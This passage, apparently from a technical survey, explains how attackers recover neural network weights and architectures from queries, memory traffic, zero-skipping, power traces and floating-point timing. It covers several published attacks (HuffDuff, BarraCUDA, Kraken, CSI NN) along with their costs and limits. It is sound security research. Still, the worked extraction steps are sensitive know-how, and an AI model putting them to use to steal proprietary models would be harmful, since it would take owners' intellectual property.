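The equation is as useful as an ordinary one, but the attacker must find out which of the four patches it belongs to. One way is to slightly change inputs that only one patch contains. Suppose the filter is again (2, −1) with bias −1, both of its positions are in one pooling window, and a search has ended at (0.99, 1, 2), slightly on the inactive side.

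| Input | z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 | z₂ = 2x₂ − x₃ − 1 | Larger value | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1, 2) | −0.02 | −1 | −0.02 | inactive |
| x₁ raised by 0.1 | 0.18 | −1 | 0.18 | active |
| x₃ raised by 0.1 | −0.02 | −1.1 | −0.02 | inactive |
| x₃ lowered by 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.9 | −0.02 | inactive |

Only the first position uses x₁ and only the second uses x₃. Changing x₁ switches the state and changing x₃ doesn't, so the first position must hold the maximum. The right equation is w₁ + w₂ + b = 0, up to the small search error. If the attacker had assumed that the second position held the maximum, they would have written w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0, which is false for this filter.

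For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, the four patches of a 2 × 2 window cover a 4 × 4 square, and each corner belongs to exactly one patch. Nudging the four corners up and down would take at most eight extra queries, compared with about 40 for the search. This test fails if the filter's corner weight is close to zero or two neurons nearly tie, but the attacker can discard such points and use others.

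In deeper layers the attacker can't change one of the layer's inputs without also changing neighbouring inputs, so the test is less direct. The attacker can instead get a provisional filter from the few points with a clear winner, then use it to calculate all four pre-activations at every other point. The winner should be the one closest to zero.

Pooling before the ReLU also makes the sign easier to find. The correct sign must make the three non-maximum pre-activations negative, and every critical point that the state oracle finds is suitable for this test. Chen and colleagues can apply it only at the rare critical points that max pooling leaves visible.

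Average pooling before the ReLU is simpler, because the convolution and the averaging are both linear and combine into one linear step. For the two positions in the example, the ReLU would receive x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 1. The attacker knows how the averaging combines the filter's weights and can solve for them directly. The attacker has to know whether the averaging comes before or after the ReLU because, unlike with max pooling, the order changes the network's outputs.

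### Skip connections

Many image networks include skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more layers and add it back later. The shortened MobileNet has none, so their effect on this attack also has to be derived rather than measured. Coqueret and colleagues already solve equations of the form needed, because they treat an always-on neuron as a weighted skip connection into the next layer.

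Suppose the addition comes just before a ReLU. The neuron's critical points then satisfy

w·h + b + s = 0,

where h is the output of the previous layer and s is the value that arrives through the skip connection. Both come from layers the attacker has already recovered. The weight on s is exactly 1 by design, which settles more than an ordinary layer does. If the true equation is 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 + s = 0, the attacker can fix the coefficient of s at 1 and solve for the values 2, −1 and −1 directly. The neuron's sign is no longer in doubt, because the wrong sign would put −1 in front of s. The scale of s itself remains unknown, so the neuron inherits the scale of the channel that s came from. This is convenient, because the copy can then add the two without any correction.

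If the addition comes after the ReLU instead, the two values reach the copy with different unknown scales, and adding them directly would mix them in the wrong proportions. The attacker can treat them as two separate inputs to the next layer and solve for a weight on each. Those weights are equal in the original network, so the attacker can compare the two scales using the ratio of the recovered weights. The attacker can also check the result, because every neuron in the next layer should give the same ratio.

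### What the MobileNet experiment found

Coqueret and colleagues trained their shortened MobileNet on CIFAR-10. It has 5,234 parameters, and the layer sizes they give break down like this:

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 324 |
| Five depthwise layers | 756 |
| Five pointwise layers | 3,040 |
| Batch normalization | 464 |
| Average pooling | 0 |
| Output layer | 650 |

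The 464 batch normalization parameters are a multiplier and a shift for each of 232 channels. The copy has 232 biases instead. The hidden layers have 4,120 weights, so the attack needs at least 4,120 critical points. The attack took about 2¹⁸·⁶ (400,000) queries, or nearly 100 for each of those points. The search alone should take about 40 queries per point. Surplus points and neurons that seldom switch probably account for much of the difference.

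The copy disagreed with the original on about 1,160 of the 10,000 test images (88.4% fidelity), although the two were almost equally accurate, at 59.2% for the copy and 59.7% for the original. Restoring the true output layer reduced the disagreements to 44 (99.56% fidelity), so the recovered convolutions are very close to the originals in practice. These figures assume a perfect oracle.

For comparison, the team trained a new network of the same design on the random queries from the search, using the original's labels. It reached about 56% accuracy on those queries. On the CIFAR-10 test images, its accuracy was only 19.6% and it agreed with the original on 21.1%, while guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so a network trained on it has little chance of learning the features that matter. The attack also trained its output layer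 on random inputs, but it did much better because the layers below were already correct.

This comparison shows that the critical points contain far more information than the labels of the same queries. It is less useful for predicting how well an attacker without a probe would do, because such an attacker would probably send ordinary photographs, which are easy to find even without the original training data, and would likely do better than 21.1%.

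The largest weight error in each layer shows how the inaccuracy builds up. The 64-bit figures come from simulating the same attack with more precise numbers.

| Layer | Type | Largest error, 32-bit | Largest error, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | standard | 0.000002 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | depthwise | not given | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | pointwise | 0.0042 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | depthwise | 0.000003 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
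| 4 | pointwise | 0.0052 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | depthwise | 0.00007 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | pointwise | 0.0010 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | depthwise | 0.0004 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 | pointwise | 0.0022 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9 | depthwise | not given | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | pointwise | 0.051 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 11 | output | 13 | 14 |

With 32-bit numbers, the pointwise layers have clearly larger errors than the depthwise layers around them. Coqueret and colleagues suggest that the larger errors come from mixing channels. That fits the geometry, since an error that rescales a whole channel cancels out of a depthwise filter's weight ratios but not out of a pointwise filter's. The number of weights per filter cannot fully explain the gap, because the filters in layer 4 have only eight weights, one fewer than a depthwise filter. The pattern is much weaker in the 64-bit column, where the errors mostly grow with depth,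 so it may have more to do with limited precision than with layer type.

The output layer's large errors come from training it on labels, and higher precision made no difference there.

Most adversarial examples made with the copy also worked on the original. The results table in the 2026 version gives a rate of 97.3% to 98.6%, depending on which of three methods produced the examples. The abstract gives 95.8%, which matches a figure in the first version of the paper and seems to be left over from it. These rates are all well above the copy's 88.4% fidelity. The examples depend on gradients that pass through all the hidden layers, and the copy's hidden layers are nearly exact.

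### How far the result reaches

Coqueret and colleagues present their work as the first recovery of depthwise separable convolutions, batch normalization and pooling by such methods. Their work is good evidence that the first two can be recovered. Li and colleagues have since copied convolutional networks with average pooling from labels alone.

The experiment provides limited evidence about pooling. The network's only pooling layer averages each of the last 64 channels over its 16 positions and passes the results straight to the output layer, so the experiment never tested recovery of a hidden layer from pooled inputs, although the algebra gives no reason to expect trouble. It also did not include max pooling, even though the paper uses max pooling to explain why query-only attacks fail.

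Network size also limits the recovery. Howard and colleagues' full MobileNet has about 4.2 million parameters, roughly 800 times as many, and 27 convolutional layers instead of 11. At the same number of queries per parameter, copying it would take about 320 million queries. That is a year of continuous measurement at ten runs per second, or 13 years with a vote over 13 traces. Errors also grow with depth, which is another concern.

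The attacker also needed to know the architecture, down to filter sizes, step sizes and padding. This may be the easiest assumption to relax. Liu and colleagues worked out even the padding and the number of output channels from the vectors that their query-only attack recovered, and signatures from a side channel contain much the same patterns. An attacker who did not know that the first layer was a convolution could treat one of its neurons as fully connected and collect 3,072 critical points for it, which would take about 123,000 queries, almost a third of what the whole attack needed. The solution would have at most 27 clearly nonzero weights, and their positions would show the filter's size.

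## What memory traffic and skipped zeros reveal about connections and weights

The attack on the shortened MobileNet assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, including the padding. If a manufacturer keeps the architecture secret, an attacker may still work it out from the traffic between the processor and its memory. On chips that leave out zeros to reduce work, the same traffic can reveal ratios between weights.

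### Layer sizes from memory traffic

Larger networks often run on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural network arithmetic. Its internal memory is usually too small for the whole network, so it fetches weights and intermediate results from separate memory chips and writes new results back. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) describes a typical attacker, who can't read the encrypted data but can see the unencrypted address of each memory access, when it happens, and whether it is a read or a write. The attacker might have a probe on the memory connection or control the device's operating system.

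Hua, Zhang and Suh showed in 2018 that memory traffic is enough to work out most of a network's structure. When the chip reads an address that it wrote earlier, a layer is using the output of a previous one. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, explain that these data dependencies show where one layer ends and the next begins, and how much data passes between them. Weights stand out because the chip reads them but never writes them. A skip connection is visible when a layer reads data from a layer earlier than the one just before it.

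For a convolution on square images, the traffic gives three totals:

inputs = W²D, outputs = V²K, weights = F²DK.

Here W and V are the input and output widths, D and K are the numbers of input and output channels, and F is the filter width. The attacker already knows W and D from the previous layer. Every answer must be a whole number, and some plausible combination of step size, padding and pooling must produce the output width V.

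More than one answer can still fit. The second layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, takes in 96 channels of 27 × 27. Hua, Zhang and Suh found two possible designs for it. The totals below follow from their dimensions:

| | True design | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Filter width | 5 | 10 |
| Output channels | 256 | 64 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3 | none |
| Output width | 13 | 26 |
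| Weights | 614,400 | 614,400 |
| Outputs written to memory | 43,264 | 43,264 |
| Multiplications | 448 million | 415 million |

The two designs move exactly the same amount of data. Their running times might differ, but the number of multiplications differs by only 7%, so the attacker would need a good model of the chip's speed to tell them apart.

In AlexNet, two designs fit the first layer, two fit the second and third layers together, one fits the fourth and six fit the fifth, which makes 2 × 2 × 1 × 6 = 24 candidates for the whole network. Hua, Zhang and Suh trained all of them and got accuracies between 46.5% and 58.8%. The real AlexNet reached 57.3%, and three of the wrong candidates did slightly better.

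An attacker who only wants a good design to train could use any of the best few candidates, but recovering the original weights requires the right one, and the most accurate candidate here was the wrong one. The residuals of the critical-point equations could identify the right candidate. Familiarity with published networks would also help, because 10 × 10 filters are rare.

The number of candidates can stay small even in deeper networks. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, consists mostly of eight copies of a small group of layers called a fire module. Hua, Zhang and Suh counted 329 valid combinations for the network, but only nine if all the modules have the same structure. Designers tend to reuse blocks in this way, though an unusual network might not fit the assumption. Short training runs can narrow the list further. The original SqueezeNet trained for about 70 passes through the training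 data, but the nine candidates already differed clearly in accuracy after three.

### Shared caches and newer chips

On an ordinary processor, an attacker may not need access to the memory connection. Programs on the same machine often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and one program can detect some of another's activity from its effect on the cache. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) uses this effect to monitor the library routines that multiply matrices. A layer's dimensions determine how often the network calls these routines and how large the matrices are. For VGG, a family of image classifiers, the attack cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16. *ZKCache* (2026) examines cache attacks on zero-knowledge machine learning, in which a service proves that it ran a model correctly without disclosing the model.

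Other attacks suit accelerators that pass data directly between many small processing units. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports recovering the structures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and the object detector YOLOv2 by exploiting the regular way these chips reuse data.

*Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) describes an attack on FINN, a framework that generates a custom accelerator for a particular network on a reprogrammable chip. The attack recovered the accelerator's hardware settings from side-channel traces with more than 95% accuracy in 337 milliseconds, and recovered them fully in 421 milliseconds by averaging four traces. It uses a classifier trained on labelled examples, so the attacker first needs traces from accelerators with known settings. The attack does not recover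 weights, but an attacker needs to know these settings before trying to read weights from the hardware.

Lee and colleagues observe that many attacks on accelerators recover only the network's architecture, not its weights. One reason is the accelerators' parallelism, which also hinders a trace-based state oracle. Another is that a dedicated circuit computes every ReLU in the same number of clock cycles, so the timing differences found on microcontrollers don't occur. However, the behavior of a chip that skips zeros does depend on the data.

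### Finding weights by counting stored outputs

Some accelerators write only non-zero outputs to memory, so the amount of data written depends on how many neurons are active. In the same 2018 paper, Hua, Zhang and Suh used this in an attack on the weights. The attacker must be able to choose inputs and observe the writes, but doesn't need to see their contents.

Suppose a filter has a weight w = 0.4 and a bias b = −0.2. The attacker sets every pixel to zero except one, whose value is x. A neuron that multiplies this pixel by w has the pre-activation 0.4x − 0.2. It is inactive while x is below 0.5. Above 0.5 it is active, and the chip has one more output to store. The attacker can narrow down the switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, as in the search for critical points. At that point w × 0.5 + b = 0, so w/b = −1/0.5 = −2.

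The count doesn't show which neuron switched, but the attacker can start with a pixel that feeds only one neuron. For example, a filter with three weights, (0.4, 0, −0.1), and the same bias has three neurons when it slides over five pixels without padding. Only the first neuron uses the first pixel.

| Pixel varied | Weights applied to it | Stored outputs change at | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
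| First | w₁ | 0.5 | w₁/b = −2 |
| Second | w₁, w₂ | 0.5 | w₂/b = 0 |
| Third | w₁, w₂, w₃ | −2 and 0.5 | w₃/b = 0.5 |

When the attacker varies the second pixel, one neuron multiplies it by w₁ and another by w₂. The attacker already knows that w₁ causes a switch at 0.5. No other switch occurs at any pixel value, so w₂ appears to be zero. When the attacker varies the third pixel, a neuron multiplies it by w₃, which causes the extra switch at −2.

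The sign is easier to find here than from the clusters of traces, where the attacker could not tell which cluster was active. The chip stores only active outputs. If the attacker sends a blank image, every neuron's pre-activation equals its bias. In this example the chip then stores nothing, so the bias is negative, which makes w₁ positive and w₃ negative.

The common factor stays unknown because the count depends only on which pre-activations are positive. A neuron with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2 also switches at 0.5 and gives the same count for every input. The attacker could recover the common factor if the chip also dropped small positive values and the attacker could change the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2 instead of 0, the example neuron's output would first appear in memory at x = 1 instead of 0.5. Raising x by 0.5 must then raise the pre-activation by 0.2, so the weight is 0.2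 / 0.5 = 0.4.

This kind of leak could give the trace-based attack the oracle it lacks for parallel chips. The count of outputs the chip writes is exact and free of measurement noise, however many neurons the chip computes at once.

The number is a total, though, and may cover many filters (AlexNet's first layer has 96). If the chip writes each channel to its own region of memory, the attacker can get a separate count for each channel. Otherwise the attacker has to work out which filter caused each change, much as query-only attackers have to work out which neuron each critical point belongs to. Memory also moves data in blocks. With 64-byte blocks, one extra single-byte output will often fit into a block the chip would have written anyway, so the attacker sees no change.

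The method also works best on the first layer, where the attacker can set one value and leave the rest at zero. In a deeper layer, changing one pixel may alter many of its inputs and switch several neurons at nearly the same point.

### Missing weights and hidden switches

In the table above, varying the pixel for the pruned weight w₂ never produces the expected switch, so the weight appears to be missing. A very small weight gives the same result if the attacker cannot make the pixel large enough. With a bias of −0.2 and pixel values between −10 and 10, any weight smaller than 0.02 in absolute value would seem to be missing.

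The attacker can improve on this by first bringing the neuron close to its switching point. Setting the first pixel to 0.49 gives the first neuron a pre-activation of −0.004. Raising the second pixel to 10 then activates the neuron if that pixel's weight exceeds 0.0004, which makes the test 50 times more sensitive. The test still only limits the size of the weight, but if the limit is low enough, a working copy can treat the weight as zero.

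Negative weights can also look like missing ones. If the input comes from a camera, pixel values can't be negative, so the attacker can't reach the switch at −2 in the last row of the table. The attacker can again solve this by using a second pixel. Setting the first pixel to 1 activates the first neuron, with a pre-activation of 0.2. As the third pixel rises, the neuron switches off at x = 2, which gives the equation w₁ + 2w₃ + b = 0. Since w₁ = −2b, the attacker gets w₃ = 0.5b, the same ratio as before.

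Pooling complicates the attack if the chip pools before it writes to memory. After a ReLU, both the maximum and the average of a window are zero only if all the neurons in the window are inactive. The chip therefore stores a value for the window as soon as one neuron is active, and the number of stored values doesn't change when others activate. This makes little difference to the attack when the bias is negative, because all the neurons are inactive on a blank image and the attacker can see when the first one activates.

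With a positive bias, the neurons in the pooling window all start out active. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the weight is −0.4. The neuron that sees the bright pixel switches off at x = 0.5, but its neighbours stay at 0.2 and keep the pooled value above zero. The attacker would have to use other pixels to switch off the neighbours before seeing the change. Average pooling didn't hide the switch in the query-only attacks, because the attacker could see the average change. Here the attacker sees only whether the average is zero, so average pooling hides the switch just as max pooling does.

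### Pruning breaks the size equations

Calculating a layer's dimensions from the volume of data assumes that the chip transfers every weight and activation. If an engineer prunes 60% of the weights in AlexNet's second layer and the chip stores only the rest, the attacker counts 245,760 weights instead of 614,400. An unpruned layer with 4 × 4 filters and 160 output channels would give the same count. So would many other designs, because the attacker doesn't know what share of the weights is missing. Activation counts are no more reliable because they change with every input.

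How well pruning hides a layer's size depends on its pattern. After structured pruning, the equations still give the size of the smaller layer that remains. An attacker who recognizes a 2:4 pattern can double the number of remaining weights to get the original number. Only unstructured pruning that removes an unknown share of the weights prevents the attacker from working out layer size from memory traffic.

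Yang and colleagues pointed out this weakness of the earlier attacks and in 2023 presented HuffDuff, which avoids it. HuffDuff works on accelerators that compress both weights and activations. It compares many inputs and looks for the effect of the image's border, rather than relying on how much data a layer moves for one input.

### How the border gives away the filter

HuffDuff sends images in which one pixel is 1 and all the others are 0. The bright pixel affects only the neurons whose receptive fields contain it. A filter with five weights in a row covers the pixel from five positions when the pixel is in the middle of the image, but from fewer when it is at the edge, because the filter's centre never leaves the image.

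Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023), in *SparseLock*, give a formula for this border effect. For a row of n pixels and a filter of 2k + 1 weights, the number of filter positions that include pixel a is

- a + k near the left edge, for a from 1 to k
- n − a + k + 1 near the right edge, for a from n − k to n
- 2k + 1 in between.

The table shows what an attacker would see while moving the bright pixel in from the left edge. For simplicity, it assumes the bias is zero and all the remaining weights are positive, so every affected neuron has an output to store.

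| Filter | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 weights | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 weights, fourth pruned | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 weights | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Pruning lowers the counts but doesn't change where they level off. Both filters of width 5 level off at the third pixel, which gives k = 2. An attacker who looked only at the highest count would conclude that the pruned filter had four weights.

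The border effect could be misleading if pruning removed a filter's outermost weight, because the counts would level off too early at one edge. This is unlikely to matter in a layer with dozens of filters, since at least one will normally keep its outermost weight. Negative weights give some of the affected neurons negative pre-activations, so those neurons store nothing. Changing the bright pixel's value from 1 to −1, where the device allows it, would make those neurons store values instead.

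Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated the attack while developing a defence against it. They used rows of 32 pixels and filters of three, five and seven weights, with up to 60% of the weights pruned. The pattern of non-zero outputs changed clearly with both the filter size and the amount of pruning, and they concluded that an attacker could reliably guess the filter size. The same idea worked on a two-dimensional image of 10 × 10 pixels.

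They also simulated the attack on all five layers of a scaled version of LeNet. The border effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened with depth, although some information still leaked. Deeper layers are harder partly because the bright pixel's influence spreads. After two layers with filters of width 3, the non-zero outputs follow the same pattern as for a single filter of width 5. An attacker who already knows the first layer can subtract its contribution, but must get each layer right before moving on to the next. LeNet is also a very small network, so this simulation provides little evidence of how the effect holds up over dozens of layers.

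To find the number of channels, which the filter's width does not determine, HuffDuff also uses the time the chip takes to compress the activations. A compression circuit generally has to process the zeros as well as the values it keeps, so its running time can scale with the full size of the layer even when the amount of data it writes does not.

HuffDuff recovers a network's architecture but not its weights. An attacker could use that architecture to train a new network from scratch. To copy the original network, the attacker would have to combine HuffDuff with one of the attacks that recover weights, such as the search for critical points.

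### What pruning may expose

Unstructured pruning hides the sizes of layers, but the positions of the missing weights may leak. Moving the bright pixel from the first position to the second normally brings in the filter's fourth weight and raises the count by one. In the third row of the last table, the count stays at 3, so the fourth weight must be missing. For a single filter with positive weights, an attacker could use this method to recover the outer part of the pruning pattern.

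For a whole layer, the attacker may see only the total count across all the filters. If that count rises by 60 in a layer with 100 filters, the weight in that position is present and positive in 60 of them, but the attacker can't tell which. The simulations of the border effect support only the recovery of filter sizes, so the claim that these steps can recover a full pruning pattern still rests on arithmetic alone.

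Lee and colleagues describe compressed formats for pruned weights that keep the remaining values in one list and their positions in another. Encryption hides the contents of both lists, but the amount of data the chip reads for each filter may still reveal how many weights remain in it. Many patterns would still be possible, about 3.3 million for a 5 × 5 filter that keeps 10 of its 25 weights.

An attacker who did learn the pattern would save a lot of work on a fully connected layer. If pruning has left a neuron 307 of its 3,072 weights and the attacker knows where they are, the attack would need about 307 critical points instead of 3,072. Without the pattern, the attacker can still solve for all the weights, most of which will come out close to zero. Knowing the pattern would save little work on a convolution with 27 weights per filter.

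Researchers have demonstrated leaks from skipped zero activations more directly than leaks of pruning patterns, but usually to learn about the data rather than the weights. In *SparseLeakyNets*, Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan (2024) used the running time of a network that skips zeros to predict which class it would output. Different inputs leave different numbers of neurons active, so the chip does different amounts of work. Aysu and Mirbagher Ajorpaz (2026) present FeatureBleed, an attack on services that add private information from their own records to a user's request before running a model. The attack infers this information from the total response time alone, without a probe or a shared cache.

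The total time is a much less precise signal than the number of outputs that one layer writes. It combines the work skipped in every layer, so changes in other neurons would usually hide the effect of a single neuron switching on or off. The total time can help separate a few classes or guess a private feature, but recovering weights requires finding the exact input at which one neuron changes state.

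## Reading weights directly from power, emission or timing

An attacker can learn only which numbers are zero from skipped zeros. The arithmetic leaks more, because the power a chip draws depends on the bits of the numbers it handles. With enough power traces, an attacker can test guesses at a weight and recover the stored number, even if the neuron never changes state or has no ReLU.

### Guessing one weight at a time

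Correlation power analysis (CPA) follows the processor through a neuron's weighted sum. The running sum z starts at zero, and each step adds one product:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ.

The attacker knows the input xᵢ and has computed zᵢ from the weights recovered so far. For every possible value of wᵢ, the attacker computes the next sum in each recorded run, predicts its leakage, and calculates how well the predictions correlate with the measured power. The attacker takes the value with the highest correlation as wᵢ and moves on to the next weight.

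Suppose the weights are whole numbers from 1 to 5, the first weight is 3, and each power reading is 10 plus twice the Hamming weight of the running sum. In four runs with first inputs of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the attacker reads 14, 14, 18 and 16.

| Guess | Predicted sums | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
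| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.00 |

Correlation is unaffected by the constant 10 and the factor of two, so the attacker doesn't need to know either. For the second weight, the attacker looks at a slightly later moment in the same four traces. If the second inputs are 4, 1, 2 and 3, a guess of 2 predicts sums of 11, 11, 19 and 27. These predictions depend on the first weight being correct.

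The guesses 1, 2 and 4 make identical predictions because doubling a whole number only shifts its binary digits. A guess of 6 would have tied with the correct answer for the same reason. Floating-point weights can be confused in a similar way, since doubling one changes only its exponent, which stores the power of two.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on network weights in *CSI NN* (2019). They held a probe over two kinds of microcontroller, sent random inputs and tested guesses for each weight between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. They targeted the product of one input and one weight. Recovering the weight took about 1,000 traces on the simpler chip and twice as many on the other. In one test they recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625, which is close enough for most purposes.

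They inferred the architecture instead of assuming that the attacker knows it. They counted neurons from the repeated pattern of multiplications in the trace and identified the activation function from its running time. To find where a layer ended, they checked whether a neuron's leakage correlated better with the inputs of the current layer or with its outputs.

The copies were about as accurate as the originals. For a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, the copy scored 98.15% and the original 98.16%. For a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutions and three max-pooling layers, the copy scored 78.11% and the original 78.47%, and the attack needed about 50,000 traces. As with the state oracle, max pooling did not prevent recovery. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

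Batina and colleagues concluded that weights can be easier to attack than cryptographic keys, because a small error in a recovered weight does little harm, and that the effort required grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Later work on deeper networks casts doubt on both conclusions.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) applied the attack to the graphics processors (GPUs) in two of Nvidia's small Jetson computers. A GPU runs thousands of overlapping calculations, and their timing varies from run to run. The team profiled an identical device to find where and when each weight leaked, and worked out the order of the additions from Nvidia's compiled code. They then recovered weights from the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier.

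With 16-bit floating-point weights, there were about 35,000 candidates between −5 and 5. The attack needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record, and then about six minutes of computing per weight. On the newer Jetson, which used 8-bit integers, recording took only a day, but one of the chip's instructions adds four products at once, so guessing the four weights together means trying about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker who can set some inputs to zero removes the other weights from the sum and has only 256 values to try.

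The network had a real architecture but random, untrained weights. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the evaluation also used the correct earlier weights and inputs when recovering each new weight, so mistakes could not build up. The evaluation is good evidence that these GPUs leak weights, but it does not show that an attacker could recover all the weights of a complete network.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the circuits that newer Nvidia chips use to multiply small matrices. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network with 8-bit weights. They knew the architecture and chose the inputs so that each result depended on a single weight.

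Kraken's main improvement relies on a convolution applying the same weight at many positions. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies one weight by 16 different inputs at once. If an attacker predicts only one of the results, the other 15 act as noise, so Kraken predicts the bit changes in all 16 and adds them up. If the 16 results vary independently and by equal amounts, this makes the correlation four times as strong and reduces the number of traces needed by a factor of about 16.

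Kraken typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. Combining three groups of results from different moments in the trace reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000 for one weight. Parallel hardware still makes the measurement noisier, but weight sharing lets the attacker use some of that noise as signal.

*Guess My Weight* instead recovered a single 32-bit floating-point weight exactly. It used a template attack, in which the attacker first learns the typical power readings for each Hamming weight from a device with known weights. Profiling took 50,000 traces on the same board that the team later attacked. The method recovered every bit in 99% of trials with 171 attack traces, and in all trials with 263 or more.

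The true weight was 1.43, and the strongest wrong candidates included half, a quarter and the negative of that value. In one run, seven traces were enough to rule out the 1,024 nearest numbers, but ruling out all such candidates took 446. The target was the first multiplication in a very small network, where the attacker chooses the input and there is no earlier sum to add. Later weights are harder to recover because they lack both of these advantages.

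### When very small numbers take longer

The running time of arithmetic can also reveal a weight. *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (Gongye, Fei and Wahl, 2020) uses subnormal numbers, which are nonzero but too close to zero for the ordinary floating-point format (below about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude for 32-bit numbers). On an Intel processor, a multiplication took about 10 clock cycles if the result was normal and 124 if it was subnormal.

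The attacker sets every input except one to zero and lowers the remaining input x, whose weight is w, until the layer suddenly takes longer. At that point |w|x is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. The slowdown occurs at x = 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸ for a weight of 0.5 and at x = 4.7 × 10⁻³⁸ for a weight of 0.25. This gives the weight's magnitude, whereas a critical point gives only ratios.

The attacker can time only the whole layer, so they can't tell from the jumps which weight belongs to which neuron. To find out, the attacker varies two inputs and looks for additions that almost cancel, which are also slow. Two products can cancel only if the same neuron adds them. The attacker then works out the remaining signs and the biases from the network's outputs.

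Gongye and colleagues recovered a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons in less than an hour. The copy matched the original's accuracy of 96.04%. Their attacker knows the network's structure, sees its outputs, times each layer precisely and can send inputs as small as 10⁻³⁸. A camera would not produce inputs that small.

They also explain how to extend the method to convolution, but did not test this extension. A corner pixel is multiplied by only one weight of the filter, so the attacker can start there and work inwards. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* describes a later attack that needs only software access and targets networks that store each weight as one of two values.

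### A perfect measurement of a whole network

The GPU attacks recovered weights only from the first one or two layers. Qaiss and colleagues asked how deep into a complete, trained network CPA could recover weights if the measurements were perfect. They simulated traces containing the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step of every sum. Their attacker knows the architecture and recovers the weights in order, relying on earlier guesses even when they are wrong.

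The main target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights, all 16-bit floating-point numbers. The simulation did not include recovering the batch normalization parameters. Even with 150,000 traces, CPA did not recover every weight exactly, whereas under the same ideal conditions it recovers an AES key from fewer than ten.

Rounding is one reason a trace may not distinguish two guesses for a weight. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, about as many as a 16-bit floating-point number. For an input of 0.5, guesses of 0.24 and 0.25 give products of 0.12 and 0.125. If the running sum is already 52.3, both new sums round to 52.4, so the predicted leakage is the same for both guesses.

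Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. When they compared each weight with an adjacent 16-bit number, the products collided for about a quarter of the inputs. The running sums collided about half the time for the second weight in a filter, and the rate approached 100% towards the end of long sums. The rate rises because the running sum tends to grow as the processor adds more products, and larger numbers have wider gaps between them. Collisions are rarer under the Hamming distance model, so it needed fewer traces throughout the study.

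The second problem is that the data vary less in deeper layers. CPA can separate two guesses only if the inputs make them predict different patterns. A classifier's layers gradually remove information that is irrelevant to the class, and ReLU sets many values to zero. If an input to some weight is nonzero in only 10 of 10,000 runs, the other 9,990 traces contain no information about that weight.

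Earlier CPA studies often used random inputs, which made the problem worse. With 10,000 traces, the attack got far fewer weights wrong using ordinary pictures than using random pixels, especially in the deeper layers. Networks with random weights also represented trained ones poorly. When the weights were spread evenly between −5 and 5, the computed values became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer onwards. With a standard random initialization, the computed values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolution on.

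The third and fifth convolutions were easier to recover exactly than the second and fourth, so depth is not the only influence. The third and fifth take their inputs from max pooling, which may pass on fewer values from inactive neurons. That would make the data more varied, but the study did not test this explanation.

The third problem concerns signs. If all the inputs to a filter are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight reverses only the sign bit of every running sum. At the first step, the register starts at zero, so the reversed weight changes every nonzero prediction by one bit, and a constant difference does not affect correlation. At later steps, the sign bit is reversed both before and after the addition, so the Hamming distance stays the same.

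Inputs of exactly zero help distinguish a weight from its negative, but only slightly. Even with thousands of these inputs, the predictions for the two had a correlation above 0.998. A noiseless measurement can still separate them, but a little noise hides the difference.

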